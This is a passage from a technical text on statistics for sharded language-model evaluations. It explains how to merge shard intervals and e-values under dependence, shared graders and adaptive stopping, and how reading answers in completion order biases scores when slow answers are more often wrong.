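### What separate intervals are good for

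The extra answers let an evaluator make claims about individual shards, such as that the model is weak at law and strong at biology. With separate intervals, all such claims are correct together with probability at least 95%. A single stream may contain a few answers from each subject, but its guarantee covers only the overall score.

Separate intervals also let the evaluator change the target weights afterwards. Suppose the final score gave equal weight to the easy and hard shards, but the evaluator later learns from usage logs that 80% of users' questions are easy. The relevant accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, not 0.70. The coordinator can apply the new weights to the existing shard intervals without rerunning anything. Hait proves that this needs no further correction, however many sets of weights the evaluator tries, because if all the shard intervals are correct, so is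 any weighted sum of them.

The coordinator can also choose the most favourable moment for each shard afterwards and sum the intervals from those moments. Choosing moments this way isn't valid when e-values are multiplied.

The union-of-intersections test can also support shard-level claims and later reweighting, if the shards' e-processes do not depend on the target weights. The combinations of shard means for which the product of the e-processes stays below 20 form a joint confidence set for all the shards. This set contains the true combination with probability at least 95%, and when it does, every weighted average of the true shard means lies within the range that the set allows.

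In the running example, this joint set gives a half-width of 0.154 for a single shard, compared with 0.121 from the separate intervals. For the equally weighted score, it gives 0.054 instead of 0.121. It is also narrower for other weights unless one shard has roughly three-quarters or more of the total weight. Separate intervals are therefore better when the main purpose is reporting individual subjects, while the joint set suits an evaluator who mainly needs an overall score but may have to change the weights.

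## What if the shards are not independent, or report only their intervals?

Fixed-width averages add up the shards' variances, and products of e-values multiply their expected values. Both steps require the shards' errors to be independent, and running the shards on separate machines does not ensure that. Shards that share questions, topics or a grader tend to have errors in the same direction.

### How shards come to share their errors

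An evaluator may run the same questions on several machines to average out the randomness in a model's answers. Suppose all eight machines in the running example receive the same 250 questions. The variance of a single answer, 0.21, then has two parts. Say that 0.15 lies between questions, because the model finds some harder than others, and 0.06 lies within questions, because the model's answer to the same question varies from run to run. Eight runs average out much of the second part, but not the luck of having drawn 250 easy or hard questions. The variance of the overall mean is

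$$\frac{0.15}{250}+\frac{0.06}{2{,}000}=0.00063,$$

which gives a standard error of about 0.025. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent would give √(0.21/2,000), or 0.010. The 2,000 answers are worth only about 333 independent ones, and even a thousand runs of each question would not bring the standard error below 0.0245.

The spread between the shards does not reveal the problem, because all eight shards have the same questions. Their means differ only through the variation within questions, so they are close together.

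| How the evaluator computes the margin | Standard error | 95% half-width | Actual coverage of the bank's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat 2,000 answers as independent | 0.010 | 0.020 | 58% |
| Use the spread between the eight shard means | 0.0055 | 0.013 | 38% |
| Average each question's eight runs, then treat the 250 averages as the data | 0.025 | 0.049 | 95% |

The target mean determines whether this dependence matters. If the evaluator only wants the model's accuracy on these particular 250 questions, the random draw of questions no longer adds error. The standard error is then √(0.06/2,000), or 0.0055, and the second row of the table applies.

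Confidence sequences can also lose coverage when the answers are dependent. Pooling the 2,000 answers in the normal-mixture formula gives an interval of ±0.034, which contains the bank's accuracy only about 83% of the time, even at a single look. Using the 250 question averages instead, which are valid observations between 0 and 1, gives ±0.097 with ρ = 62.5.

Related questions cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose the bank has eight questions on each reading passage, the evaluator sends one to each shard, and scores on the same passage have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the overall mean grows by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, so the correct 95% half-width is 0.031 instead of 0.020. Sending each whole passage to a single shard makes the shards independent, so the spread between their means reflects the true error, but the correct half-width is still 0.031. Within a shard,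 the e-process then has to bet on the average score for each passage instead of on single answers, because the first answer about a passage helps predict the second.

A shared baseline has a similar effect. *Dynamic e-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence* (De Heide, 2026) discusses medical trials in which several treatments share one control group. If treatment and control outcomes vary equally, any two comparisons have a correlation of one half. The same happens if eight shards test a new model on separate questions but all subtract the same stored estimate of an older model's accuracy. If that estimate is as noisy as a single shard's mean, the true standard error of the average difference is 2.1 times what the evaluator would calculate by treating the shards as independent.

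Many evaluations also use one language model to grade all the answers. Suppose the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. The evaluated model's graded accuracy is 0.715 in every shard, although its true accuracy is 0.70. A planned 95% interval from 2,000 answers contains the true accuracy about 68% of the time. With 8,000 answers, the coverage falls to about 16%, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

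No merging rule can remove an error that all the shards share. A strict grader and a model with accuracy 0.715 would produce the same shard results as this lenient grader and a model with accuracy 0.70, so no formula using those results can distinguish the two cases. The evaluator needs outside information, such as a human check of a random sample of the graded answers, and has to add the uncertainty of that check to the margin.

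### Averaging e-values instead of multiplying them

Suppose eight shards each bet everything on heads for the same toss of a fair coin. Each e-value is either 2 or 0, with an expected value of 1. The product is 256 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 128. With eight separate coins, the product would be 256 with probability 1/256, and its expected value would be 1.

Smaller bets make the failure less extreme but are still unsafe. Suppose the eight machines run the same 250 questions on a deterministic model, so all eight e-values are equal. If they test the true accuracy of 0.65 against an alternative of 0.70, the product reaches 20 whenever each e-value reaches 1.45. The product reaches 20 in about 14% of these evaluations, compared with about 0.14% when the shards are independent.

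The average of the e-values does not have this weakness. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, however the quantities depend on one another. So if each $E_k(m)$ has an expected value of at most 1, then so does

$$\frac{E_1(m)+E_2(m)+\dots+E_8(m)}{8}.$$

The coordinator can again keep every candidate mean for which this average is below 20, and the resulting set has at least 95% coverage.

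If nothing is known about the dependence, there is essentially no better choice than averaging the shards' e-values. Vovk and Wang, in *E-values* (2019), proved that whenever another valid rule that treats the shards alike gives a result above 1, the average is at least as large. Ramdas and Wang give a short proof by contradiction. Suppose that for some list of e-values another such rule gives b, larger than both 1 and the list's average. Let a be the larger of 1 and that average. Assign the listed values to the shards in random order, then with probability 1 − 1/a replace them all with zeros. Each shard's value then has an expected value of at most 1, so it is an e-value. But the other rule gives b with probability at least 1/a, so its expected value is at least b/a, which is more than 1, and the rule is not valid.

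If the rule may treat the shards differently, the only options worth considering are weighted averages of the e-values and the constant 1, with weights chosen in advance. De Heide shows that continual inspection adds no other options, because any rule that merges the current values of several e-processes into a new e-process, whatever their dependence, must also be valid for merging single e-values.

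Averaging loses the most when all the shards hold moderate evidence. Eight e-values of 4.09 have a product of about 78,000, but their average is still 4.09. If only one shard holds strong evidence and the other seven have e-values near zero, that shard needs an e-value of 160 for the average to reach 20. In the earlier example of testing 0.60 against 0.70, a shard would need about 235 answers for this instead of 140. Multiplication would do worse here, because the seven values near zero would make the product tiny.

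In the running example, averaging gives a half-width of about 0.076 if the shards are independent and 0.097 if they are identical. A single shard of 250 answers also gives 0.097. Averaging preserves the guarantee but recovers little of the precision that eight shards could provide.

Adding shards later is also less simple with averages than with products. Suppose an evaluator runs one shard whose e-value is 2 or 0 with equal probability, stops if it is 2, and otherwise runs a second, independent shard of the same kind and averages the two e-values. The final value is 2 half of the time. The other half of the time, its expected value is 0.5, the average of 0 from the first shard and an expected 1 from the second. The overall expected value is 1.25, which exceeds the limit of 1, so the result is not an e-value.

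The remedy is to reserve weight for future shards at the outset and to count a shard that has not started as 1. With two shards weighted 1/2 each, a first result of 2 becomes 1.5 while the second shard has not started, and the overall expected value returns to 1. De Heide proves a related result for lists of hypotheses that grow during a study. If adding a dormant entry must never lower the current evidence, then each entry needs a permanent weight, and the weights can't sum to more than 1. For example, if the first three weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the first entry has an e-value of 9 while the other two are dormant, the merged value is 1 + ½ × 8 = 5, however many dormant entries are on the list. A plain average would fall from 9 to 5 to 3.7 as the two dormant entries joined. Equal weights are impossible if the list has no end, because repeating any fixed positive weight would eventually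 push the total above 1.

### When the stopping rule uses more information than the e-process

Averaging requires each shard's e-value to have an expected value of at most 1 when the shard stops. If each shard's stopping rule uses only that shard's own record, this holds under any dependence between shards. A coordinator who uses the whole log to decide when shards stop can violate this requirement.

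*Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives a small example. One shard bets on a fair coin, multiplying its wealth by 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. A second shard receives the same tosses one step earlier. After the first toss, the coordinator looks at the second shard's record and lets the first shard continue to its second toss only if that toss will be heads.

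| First toss | Second toss | First shard stops after | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 2 tosses | 2.25 |
| Heads | Tails | 1 toss | 1.50 |
| Tails | Heads | 2 tosses | 0.75 |
| Tails | Tails | 1 toss | 0.50 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average wealth is 1.25, even though the coin is fair. The stopping rule is valid for the full log, which includes the second shard's record, but not for the first shard's record alone.

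This can happen in an evaluation if two machines run the same questions in the same order and one is a question ahead. "Stop one answer before the first mistake" is not normally a stopping time, but here the slower machine can follow that rule by reading the faster machine's log. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question and its true accuracy is 0.60, a bet on 0.70 stopped this way has an expected value of 1.33.

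Independent shards avoid the problem because, as with products, the rest of the log doesn't help to predict a shard's next answer. Wang and colleagues prove this for every e-process. Each one lies on or below some test supermartingale $N_t$, and independence gives

$$\mathbb{E}[N_{t+1}\mid \text{whole log}] = \mathbb{E}[N_{t+1}\mid \text{own record}] \le N_t.$$

So $N_t$ is also a test supermartingale with respect to the whole log, and the e-process it bounds from above stays valid at any stopping time based on that log.

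This argument doesn't need full independence. Wang and colleagues also allow any dependence between results that arrive at the same step, as long as earlier results don't help to predict the new ones. Eight machines that answer the same random questions in lockstep meet this condition, so the coordinator can average their e-processes and stop at any complete step. But the coordinator must not base the decision to stop on the next question, because a bet on overall accuracy is fair only before anyone knows whether that question is easy or hard.

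A single shard can have the same problem if its e-process uses a reduced version of its data. In the randomness test of Choe and Ramdas described earlier, the e-process used only a measure of how each new observation compared with the earlier ones. When stopped on a pattern in the raw data, it averaged 1.39, above the limit of 1. A second e-process for the same hypothesis, built on the full data, averaged 0.25 under the same stopping rule.

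Choe and Ramdas repair such a process with an adjuster, an increasing function A that satisfies

$$\int_1^\infty \frac{A(x)}{x^2}\,dx \le 1.$$

The coordinator applies A to the highest value the e-process has reached so far and uses the result in place of the current value. The integral is the expected value of the adjusted peak in the worst case that Ville's inequality allows. That inequality covers the whole path at once, whatever the stopping rule, so the adjusted value stays valid however much extra information the coordinator uses.

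The default adjuster in their paper is

$$A(x)=\frac{x-1-\log x}{(\log x)^2}.$$

For a large peak x, the default adjuster divides x by roughly the square of its logarithm. A peak of 100 becomes 4.5, and a peak of 1,000 becomes 21. Reaching an adjusted value of 20 requires a peak of about 950. In the example of testing 0.60 against 0.70, that takes about 320 answers, compared with 140 without adjustment. The simpler adjuster √x − 1 is better for a single test at the 5% level because it needs a peak of only 441, or about 280 answers. It gives larger values than the default for peaks between about 3 and 5,300, and smaller values outside that range.

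Choe and Ramdas's full procedure, adjust-then-combine, adjusts only the e-processes that use a reduced record, then averages them with the others using weights fixed in advance. In their randomness test, adjustment lowered the mean stopped value from 1.39 to 0.60. They also simulated a series in which the share of ones fell from 50% to 20% for 100 observations. The unadjusted process rose to about 10,000 and the combined one to about 100, which is still strong evidence. When the series returned to normal, the unadjusted process gradually lost its gains, but the combined one kept its own because it depends on the peak.

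The loss does not depend on how much information the reduced record leaves out. A correction with a smaller loss may exist for a particular problem, and sometimes it is enough to wait. For example, if an e-process updates only after each complete reading passage, the coordinator can wait until the passage is finished before deciding whether to stop.

Confidence sequences need no adjustment. They bound the probability of ever missing θ, so a coordinator can stop them using any information.

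### Merging intervals for a common mean

Sometimes the coordinator receives only an interval from each shard, perhaps because privacy rules forbid sharing anything else. If all the shards have the same target mean, that mean should lie in every interval, so an obvious rule is to keep only the values that all the intervals contain.

Eight 95% intervals can miss on different occasions, so their intersection is guaranteed to contain θ only 60% of the time (1 − 8 × 0.05). To guarantee 95% under any dependence, each shard must use an eighth of the error rate, as for summed intervals. In the running example, each interval then has a half-width of 0.121. The intersection has the same half-width if the shards are identical, but is narrower, typically ±0.080, if they are independent, because their centres differ by chance.

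As with products of separately mixed e-values, disagreement between shards makes the result look more precise. If the shards disagree enough, the intersection of their intervals is empty. This happens at most 5% of the time if the assumptions hold, so an empty intersection is a reason to check whether the shards share a target mean.

One faulty shard can also make the intersection exclude the true value. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) studies a rule that tolerates some failures by keeping every value that lies in more than half of the intervals. If each interval has an error rate of α, the merged set contains the true value with probability at least 1 − 2α, regardless of how the intervals depend on each other.

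The proof uses Markov's inequality. The expected fraction of intervals that miss θ is at most α. The vote excludes θ only if at least half of them miss it, which has probability at most α/(1/2) = 2α.

The vote's error rate can be as high as twice each shard's. Suppose exactly four of the eight shards, chosen at random, miss θ in 10% of evaluations, and none miss it in the rest. Each shard then misses θ 5% of the time, but the vote excludes it 10% of the time.

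The rule also works for confidence sequences. At any stopping time, each sequence covers θ with probability at least 1 − α, so the vote covers it with probability at least 1 − 2α. Coverage at every stopping time is equivalent to simultaneous coverage at all sample sizes, so the vote combines K confidence sequences of level 1 − α into one of level 1 − 2α.

A merged level of 95% therefore requires each shard to use an error rate of 0.025. With 250 answers and ρ = 62.5, each shard's half-width is 0.106. When the sh intervals have equal width, the vote gives an interval centred near the median of the shard means and no wider than the originals. With eight shards, the merged half-width is 0.106 if the shards are identical and typically about 0.102 if they are independent. Adding shards does not narrow the interval much, and 800 shards of 250 answers each would still give about ±0.106.

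This is slightly worse than choosing one shard in advance and ignoring the other seven, which gives ±0.097 at the 95% level. Gasparin and Ramdas make a similar comparison with three nested intervals of widths 10, 8 and 3. The vote returns the interval of width 8, while picking one at random gives an average width of 7 and needs no allowance for a doubled error rate.

The vote protects against a faulty shard. Suppose one of the eight is broken and its interval always misses θ. The vote excludes θ only if at least three of the other seven also miss, which has probability at most 7 × 0.025/3, or 5.8%. An intersection would always fail here, and an average of e-values could fail too, because a broken shard may report a very large e-value against the true mean.

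The vote gives such a wide interval because it averages crude e-values. For each candidate mean, an interval with error rate α amounts to an e-value of 1/α if it excludes the candidate and 0 if it does not. A candidate just outside a shard's interval therefore counts the same as one far outside it, and a candidate just inside counts as though there were no evidence against it. Averaging the original e-values keeps these differences in the strength of evidence and gives ±0.076 for independent shards.

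Gasparin and Ramdas give several ways to narrow the interval that the vote produces. If each shard reports its interval only once, the coordinator can process the shards in random order, retake the vote after adding each one, and keep only the values that pass every time. The guarantee remains 1 − 2α, and the result is never wider than the ordinary vote's. In the running example with independent shards, the result would be ±0.09 or less.

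Knowing that the shards are independent helps more, because several are then unlikely to miss at once. With eight intervals that each have a 5% error rate, the vote would fail only about 0.04% of the time. Gasparin and Ramdas use the binomial distribution to set a stricter threshold. Alternatively, the evaluator can combine a stricter threshold with narrower intervals. If each shard uses an error rate of 11%, the chance that three or more of the eight ever miss is 5%, so the coordinator can keep the values that lie in at least six intervals. In the running example, this gives a half-width of about 0.073, still more than twice the 0.034 from pooled answers.

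| What the coordinator merges | Half-width, independent shards | Half-width, identical shards | Valid under any dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled answers | 0.034 | not valid | No |
| Intervals, at least six of eight | 0.073 | not valid | No |
| E-values, averaged | 0.076 | 0.097 | Yes |
| Intervals, intersection | 0.080 | 0.121 | Yes |
| One shard chosen in advance | 0.097 | 0.097 | Yes |
| Intervals, majority vote | 0.102 | 0.106 | Yes |

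### What each shard should report

If the shards are independent and share a common mean, the coordinator can recover the pooled interval from each shard's count of answers and total score. If scores are graded instead of right or wrong, the sum of squared scores also helps the coordinator estimate the variance.

The coordinator can sometimes work these numbers out from an interval. If a shard reports 0.70 ± 0.097 and the coordinator knows it used the normal mixture with ρ = 62.5 and α = 0.05, the coordinator can infer from the half-width that there were about 250 answers, and then from the centre that about 175 were correct. It cannot do this if the shard has cut off its interval at 0 or 1, or has not disclosed its formula.

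When shards share questions or passages, the coordinator needs more than two totals from each shard. With 250 questions run eight times, it needs to know how often the model answered each question correctly, so each shard should report its scores with question identifiers. When different questions share a passage, a total and a count for each passage are enough. Each shard should also report which grading model it used, because the coordinator cannot detect a shared grader from the scores.

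If a shard can't release question-level scores, it can report its e-values for an agreed list of candidate means, such as 0.600 to 0.800 in steps of 0.001. The coordinator can average the e-values for each candidate across shards, whatever the dependence between the shards. If the coordinator may have stopped a shard using information from outside that shard's record, the shard should also report the peak of each e-process so the coordinator can apply an adjuster.

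## What if results are counted in the order they finish?

The calculations so far assume that the coordinator reads answers in the order the machines asked the questions. When many machines work on questions of different lengths, the quick answers arrive first. If quick answers are also more often right, the early score is too high.

Suppose 60% of the questions take one minute each and the model answers them with accuracy 0.8, while the other 40% take ten minutes each and the model answers them with accuracy 0.3. The true mean accuracy is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. Each machine draws questions at random from the whole bank and works through them one at a time. After five minutes, the coordinator stops all the machines and averages the finished answers. No ten-minute question has finished, so the average is about 0.80. Each machine finishes 1.38 answers on average, so 100 machines give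 0.80 ± 0.07, and 10,000 machines give 0.80 ± 0.007.

A later deadline reduces the error, but adding machines does not.

| Deadline | Finished answers per machine | Average score with very many machines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.4 | 0.800 |
| 10 minutes | 1.9 | 0.694 |
| 20 minutes | 4.1 | 0.659 |
| 1 hour | 13.2 | 0.618 |
| 8 hours | 104 | 0.602 |

### Why adding machines doesn't help

Simulation researchers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they began running copies of the same simulation on many processors. Philip Heidelberger of IBM showed in 1988 that the average of all runs finished by a fixed deadline generally converges to the wrong value as the number of processors grows. Glynn and Heidelberger (1991), in *Analysis of Parallel Replicated Simulations Under a Completion Time Constraint*, review that result and derive corrections.

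Let N be the number of answers a machine has finished by the deadline. With many machines, the overall average converges to the expected total score per machine divided by E[N]. N is not a stopping time, so Wald's identity does not guarantee that this ratio equals θ. For example, whether N = 3 depends on how long the fourth question takes, because the machine must finish its third answer before the deadline but not its fourth.

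N + 1 is a stopping time. It counts the question in progress at the deadline as well, and a machine starts that question only because the clock has not yet run out, which it knows beforehand. Wald's identity therefore applies to N + 1 answers, and subtracting the last one gives the exact error of the average in the limit of many machines:

$$\frac{E[X_1+\dots+X_N]}{E[N]}-\theta=\frac{\theta-E[X_{N+1}]}{E[N]}.$$

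The error depends on how the question in progress differs from an ordinary one and on the number of answers per machine, but not on the number of machines. Long questions are more likely to be in progress. In the example, after an hour or so, about 87% of machines are working on a ten-minute question, although only 40% of the questions are that long. The expected score on the question in progress is about 0.365, so the error is about 0.235 divided by the number of answers per machine.

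Letting every machine finish its current question removes the error. At the five-minute deadline, each machine has finished 1.38 questions on average and is working on another, which is a long one 95% of the time. Once the questions in progress are done, the average machine has 1.43 right answers from 2.38 questions, a ratio of 0.60.

The drawback is having to wait for the slowest machine. If run times are exponential, the expected wait after the deadline is the mean run time multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/P for P machines, which grows like the natural logarithm of P. With the example's mean of 4.6 minutes, the expected wait is about 12 minutes for 8 machines and about 34 for 1,000. Glynn and Heidelberger report logarithmic growth for a variety of run-time distributions, but not every distribution produces it. If no question takes longer than ten minutes, the wait never exceeds ten minutes,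 and if a few questions take extremely long, the wait can grow much faster than the logarithm.

### Why no formula can correct the finished answers alone

A better estimator does not generally remove the need to wait. Glynn and Heidelberger prove that, unless every run is sure to finish by a fixed deadline, no estimator based only on the results available at that deadline can converge to the right value for every distribution of scores and run times.

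The proof compares any distribution of scores with a second one, made by adding 1 to every score whose run lasts beyond the deadline. The two have different true means, but the results visible at the deadline are identical, so the estimator gives the same value for both and must be wrong for at least one.

In the example, if the model's accuracy on the ten-minute questions were 0.9 instead of 0.3, the true mean would be 0.84 instead of 0.60, but the machines would still report the same results after five minutes. A coordinator can learn from the first question on each machine that 48% of questions are answered correctly within five minutes and 40% do not finish by then. The true mean therefore lies between 0.48 and 0.88, and adding machines cannot narrow that range.

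### Zhang and Chen's formula

In *Statistical Analysis of Simulation Output from Parallel Computing*, Zhang and Chen (2017) calculate the exact bias for a simple case where run time is exponentially distributed and output is proportional to run time. An example is a simulation that measures how long a queue takes to overflow. Long runs have high outputs, so the average of the finished runs is too low.

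Their general formula allows machines of different speeds, but it simplifies at two extremes. Let s be the deadline divided by the mean run time. The bias, as a fraction of the true mean, is

$$-\frac{s}{e^{s}-1}\ \text{ for one machine, and tends to }\ -\frac{1-e^{-s}}{s}\ \text{ for very many equal machines.}$$

| Deadline, in mean run times | Bias, one machine | Bias, very many machines |
|---|---|---|
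| 1 | −58% | −63% |
| 5 | −3.4% | −20% |
| 10 | −0.05% | −10% |
| 100 | none | −1% |

Their figure for 1, 2, 10, 50 and 100 machines has the same pattern, with the worst bias for many machines and short deadlines. A single machine that runs for 100 mean run times has practically no bias. If the evaluator splits the same computing time across 100 machines, each running for one mean run time, the average is about 63% too low.

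Zhang and Chen correct the bias without waiting for unfinished runs. They know how long each of these runs has lasted by the deadline, so they treat it as censored data, as medical statisticians treat patients who are still alive when a study ends. Their method also infers which machine produced each output, in case a cloud service doesn't record it. In their simulation, the mean run time was 200 units on the fastest machines and the deadline was 800. Waiting for unfinished runs would have extended the experiment to about 1,500 units with 10 machines and 2,200 with 100. Their estimate was available at 800 and had little bias.

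This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because the method assumes that the run time determines the output through a known formula. The length of an unfinished run therefore gives information about its result. An evaluator who has waited five minutes for an answer to a test question has no such formula to tell whether the answer will be right.

### Averaging each machine first

A simpler correction is to average each machine's answers separately and then weight the machines equally. It works because of an identity used in *Bias Properties of Budget Constrained Simulations* (Glynn and Heidelberger, 1990). If a machine finished three answers, for example, each was equally likely to have come first, so their expected average equals the expected first answer. A machine's first answer is a random draw from the bank as long as every machine has time to finish one.

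In the example, equal weighting gives exactly 0.60 on average at any deadline of ten minutes or more, while pooling the answers gives 0.694 at ten minutes. Pooling goes wrong because machines that draw short questions finish more of them and so get more weight.

This reverses the earlier advice for shards that stop on their own results, where weighting by size removed most of the bias. Those shards stopped at a stopping time, but shards cut off by a deadline do not. Finishing the current question helps when the coordinator pools all the answers, and equal weighting helps when it does not wait, but the two repairs should not be combined. According to the 1990 paper, if a single machine finishes its current run before averaging, the bias shrinks only like 1 divided by the deadline, whereas the average of just the runs finished by the deadline has a smaller bias.

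Reia and Fontanari (2026), in *Renewal Bias in Parallel Simulations of Absorbing Processes*, studied a more drastic version that keeps only the first run from each machine. Their model has a fast outcome with probability 0.25 and a slow one that takes five times as long on average. At very short deadlines, the fast outcome makes up 62.5% of finished runs. When the deadline is twice the mean run time, pooling all finished runs leaves a bias of 0.086, and keeping only the first runs leaves 0.045. At five times the mean run time, the biases are 0.036 and 0.003.

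Keeping only first runs discards data, so pooling is still more accurate when there are few machines. In their simulations, the first-run method became more accurate at about 30 machines for the shorter deadline and about 120 for the longer one. An evaluator who knows which machine produced each answer can do better by weighting the machine averages equally. By the identity above, this has the same expected value as keeping only first runs, and its variance is smaller because it uses all the answers.

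### Preselected machines

Equal weighting is still biased if some machines have finished nothing by the deadline. Glynn and Heidelberger remove that remaining bias by letting each such machine finish its first run. To reduce the wait, they also propose doing this only on a group of machines chosen before the start:

1. At the deadline, average the machine averages, counting a machine with no finished answer as 0.
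2. Let each preselected machine with no finished answer complete its first question.
3. Over all the preselected machines, average the scores of these late answers, counting a machine that had finished something in time as 0.
4. Add the two averages.

In the example with a five-minute deadline, the first average has an expected value of 0.48 and the second 0.12, which add up to 0.60. The evaluator must choose the group in advance, because using whichever unfinished questions finish next would again favour the quick ones.

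With 1,000 machines and 100 of them preselected, about 40 machines continue past the deadline instead of 400. The 95% half-width rises from 0.028 to 0.067 because the estimate for all the slow questions is based on so few late answers. Preselecting half of the machines gives a half-width of 0.034. Glynn and Heidelberger recommend preselecting a fixed fraction of the machines, and the loss of precision fades as the deadline gets longer.

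### Confidence sequences in completion order

A deadline can invalidate even an anytime-valid interval if the coordinator feeds it answers in the order they finish. The interval's bets against the true mean are fair only if the next score has that mean given everything observed so far. In the example, the next answer to arrive during the first nine minutes has mean 0.8, whatever the earlier ones were. A bet against the true mean of 0.60 therefore favours the sceptic, whose wealth grows.

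With 1,000 machines, about 600 answers arrive after one minute. The normal mixture with ρ = 500 then gives an interval of 0.80 ± 0.07, which excludes the true mean. About 160 answers would have been enough to exclude it.

Removing the deadline does not help. If an evaluator sends out all 20,000 questions at once and stops when the first 2,000 answers are in, all 2,000 are answers to short questions. Reia and Fontanari found the same effect in a simulation of how cultures spread. They stopped after 50,000 runs had finished instead of at a fixed time, and runs that quickly froze into many small cultural regions were overrepresented.

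### Reading one queue in dispatch order

The usual fix in simulation is to put the results back in the order the runs were sent out. *Efficient Ranking and Selection in Parallel Computing Environments* (Ni, Henderson and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure that picks the best of more than a million simulated systems on about a thousand processor cores. The coordinator numbers each batch of runs before sending it out, the machine returns that number with the results, and the coordinator uses the batches in numerical order. If a batch finishes early, the coordinator holds it until the lower-numbered ones arrive.

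The coordinator puts the randomly drawn questions into one numbered queue. Each free machine takes the next question, and the coordinator reads the answers in queue order up to the first unfinished question. The time spent on earlier questions affects which machine receives question 500, but not which question it is. Its score therefore still has the target mean given the answers before it, if all the machines run the model the same way.

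The coordinator can read this queue at any clock time. The number of answers it can read at that moment depends on the length of the first unfinished question, so it is not a stopping time. But a confidence sequence keeps its coverage however clock time determines the sample size, even if the coordinator looks at the held-back answers when deciding whether to stop.

With eight machines, few answers have to wait. While one machine works on a ten-minute question, the other seven finish about 15 more, which is less than 1% of a 2,000-answer evaluation. With 1,000 machines and a five-minute deadline, the machines finish about 1,380 answers, but on average the coordinator can read only 1.5 of them before reaching an unfinished question. The interval then covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1, which is appropriate because the slow questions are still missing. Ten minutes later, the coordinator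 can read the answers to all of the about 2,380 questions sent out in the first five minutes.

### Why separately clocked shards need more care

It is not safe to multiply e-values from shards that all stop at the same clock time, because the position of the last answer a shard finishes before the deadline is not a stopping time. This is true even if each shard reads its answers in the right order.

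Suppose each machine in the example tests the true mean of 0.60 against an alternative of 0.80. A right answer multiplies the machine's wealth by 1.33 and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.5. At the five-minute deadline, the expected wealth on one machine is 1.28. The product over eight independent machines has an expected value of 7.1. With 24 machines, the product reaches 20 about half the time, even though the hypothesis being tested is true. This is the same mistake as choosing each shard's stopping point in hindsight, except that here the deadline determines where each shard stops.

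If each machine finishes its current question and includes the answer, the expected wealth returns to exactly 1, and the coordinator can multiply the results. The late answers correct the excess because most are to long questions, where the model does badly. Alternatively, if all the shards draw from the whole bank, the coordinator can combine their records into one log, sorted by when each question was sent out, and read it up to the first unfinished question.

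An evaluator can safely use the single queue for a confidence set, but the queue's e-value at a clock time has the same defect as a shard's. Before multiplying that e-value by one from another evaluation, the evaluator should wait for the question blocking the queue to finish.

If the shards contain different subjects, the machines working on faster subjects finish more questions, so the coordinator needs target weights even when the deadline is late.

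### Do slow answers tend to be wrong?

Completion order causes bias only if running time is related to the score. Many measurements show such a relationship in language models that reason at length before answering. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that, for both models tested on the MATH set of mathematics problems, wrong answers averaged over 6,000 tokens (word fragments) and right ones under 3,000. *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found a similar ratio for DeepSeek R1 on medical questions, with 8,118 characters of reasoning for wrong answers and 3,648 for right ones. *MolecularIQ* (2026) found the same pattern on chemistry questions in the ten best models it tested.

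Hard questions could fully explain why wrong answers take longer, since they need longer answers and are more often answered wrongly. *ShorterBetter* (2025) therefore compared answers to the same question. It generated ten answers to each of 150 mathematics problems with two small reasoning models, and kept the problems that had both right and wrong answers. The wrong answers were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. Some wrong answers are long because the model reaches its length limit, but *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that the link between length and error holds well below the limit.

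*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found this pattern in reasoning models but no stable relationship in models that answer without extended reasoning. The measurements are also of answer length, not time, although on fixed hardware the time a model takes to write an answer is roughly proportional to its length.

Some developers deliberately exploit the link between finishing time and correctness. *First Finish Search* (2025) runs several attempts at a question in parallel and keeps whichever finishes first. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a related method, short-m@k, which runs k attempts, stops when the first m have finished their reasoning, and takes a majority vote among those m. Both methods raise accuracy because attempts that finish early are more often correct, which is also why a deadline inflates a score.

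The size of the effect in an evaluation depends mainly on how many answers each machine finishes. Suppose the true accuracy is 0.70, as in the running example, and right answers average 3,000 tokens while wrong ones average 6,000. With 2,000 pooled answers, the usual 95% confidence interval has a half-width of 0.020. If the lengths are exponentially distributed, Reia and Fontanari's formulas give the following bias for those 2,000 answers.

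| Machines | Answers per machine | Bias from a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 250 | 0.0006 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.065 |

An evaluator can ignore the problem with eight machines, but with 200 the coverage of the ordinary interval falls to roughly 65%. "Machines" here means questions in progress at the same time, and one server can handle hundreds.

If n answers have finished and R are still in progress, including the unfinished ones can change the average by at most R/(n + R), however long the answers are. With 8 unfinished answers and 2,000 finished ones, that is 0.004. *Asynchronous, Generation-Free ABC* (2026) proves a similar bound for a method that fits simulation models to data. In its largest runs, about 48 of 12,900 simulations were unfinished at the deadline, and letting them finish moved the estimated means by at most 0.013.

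### Time limits that count as failures

An evaluator can also give each question its own time limit and mark late answers as wrong. With a five-minute limit, the target mean in the example becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.48. This is the probability of a right answer within five minutes, which is a legitimate target but different from 0.60. The clock has to start when a machine begins the question, so a question sent out in minute four has until minute nine. The coordinator still needs to read the results in dispatch order, because the one-minute answers arrive before the five-minute failures.

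Time limits strongly affect tests of AI agents, which work on a task in many steps. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audits Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing computer commands. Over half of the failed trials in the benchmark's revised version ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% to 68% depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools.

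They then extended the time limits to as much as 32 times the original. Under the standard limits, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with one harness than with another, and the extra time removed most of that gap. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in ability was due to speed.

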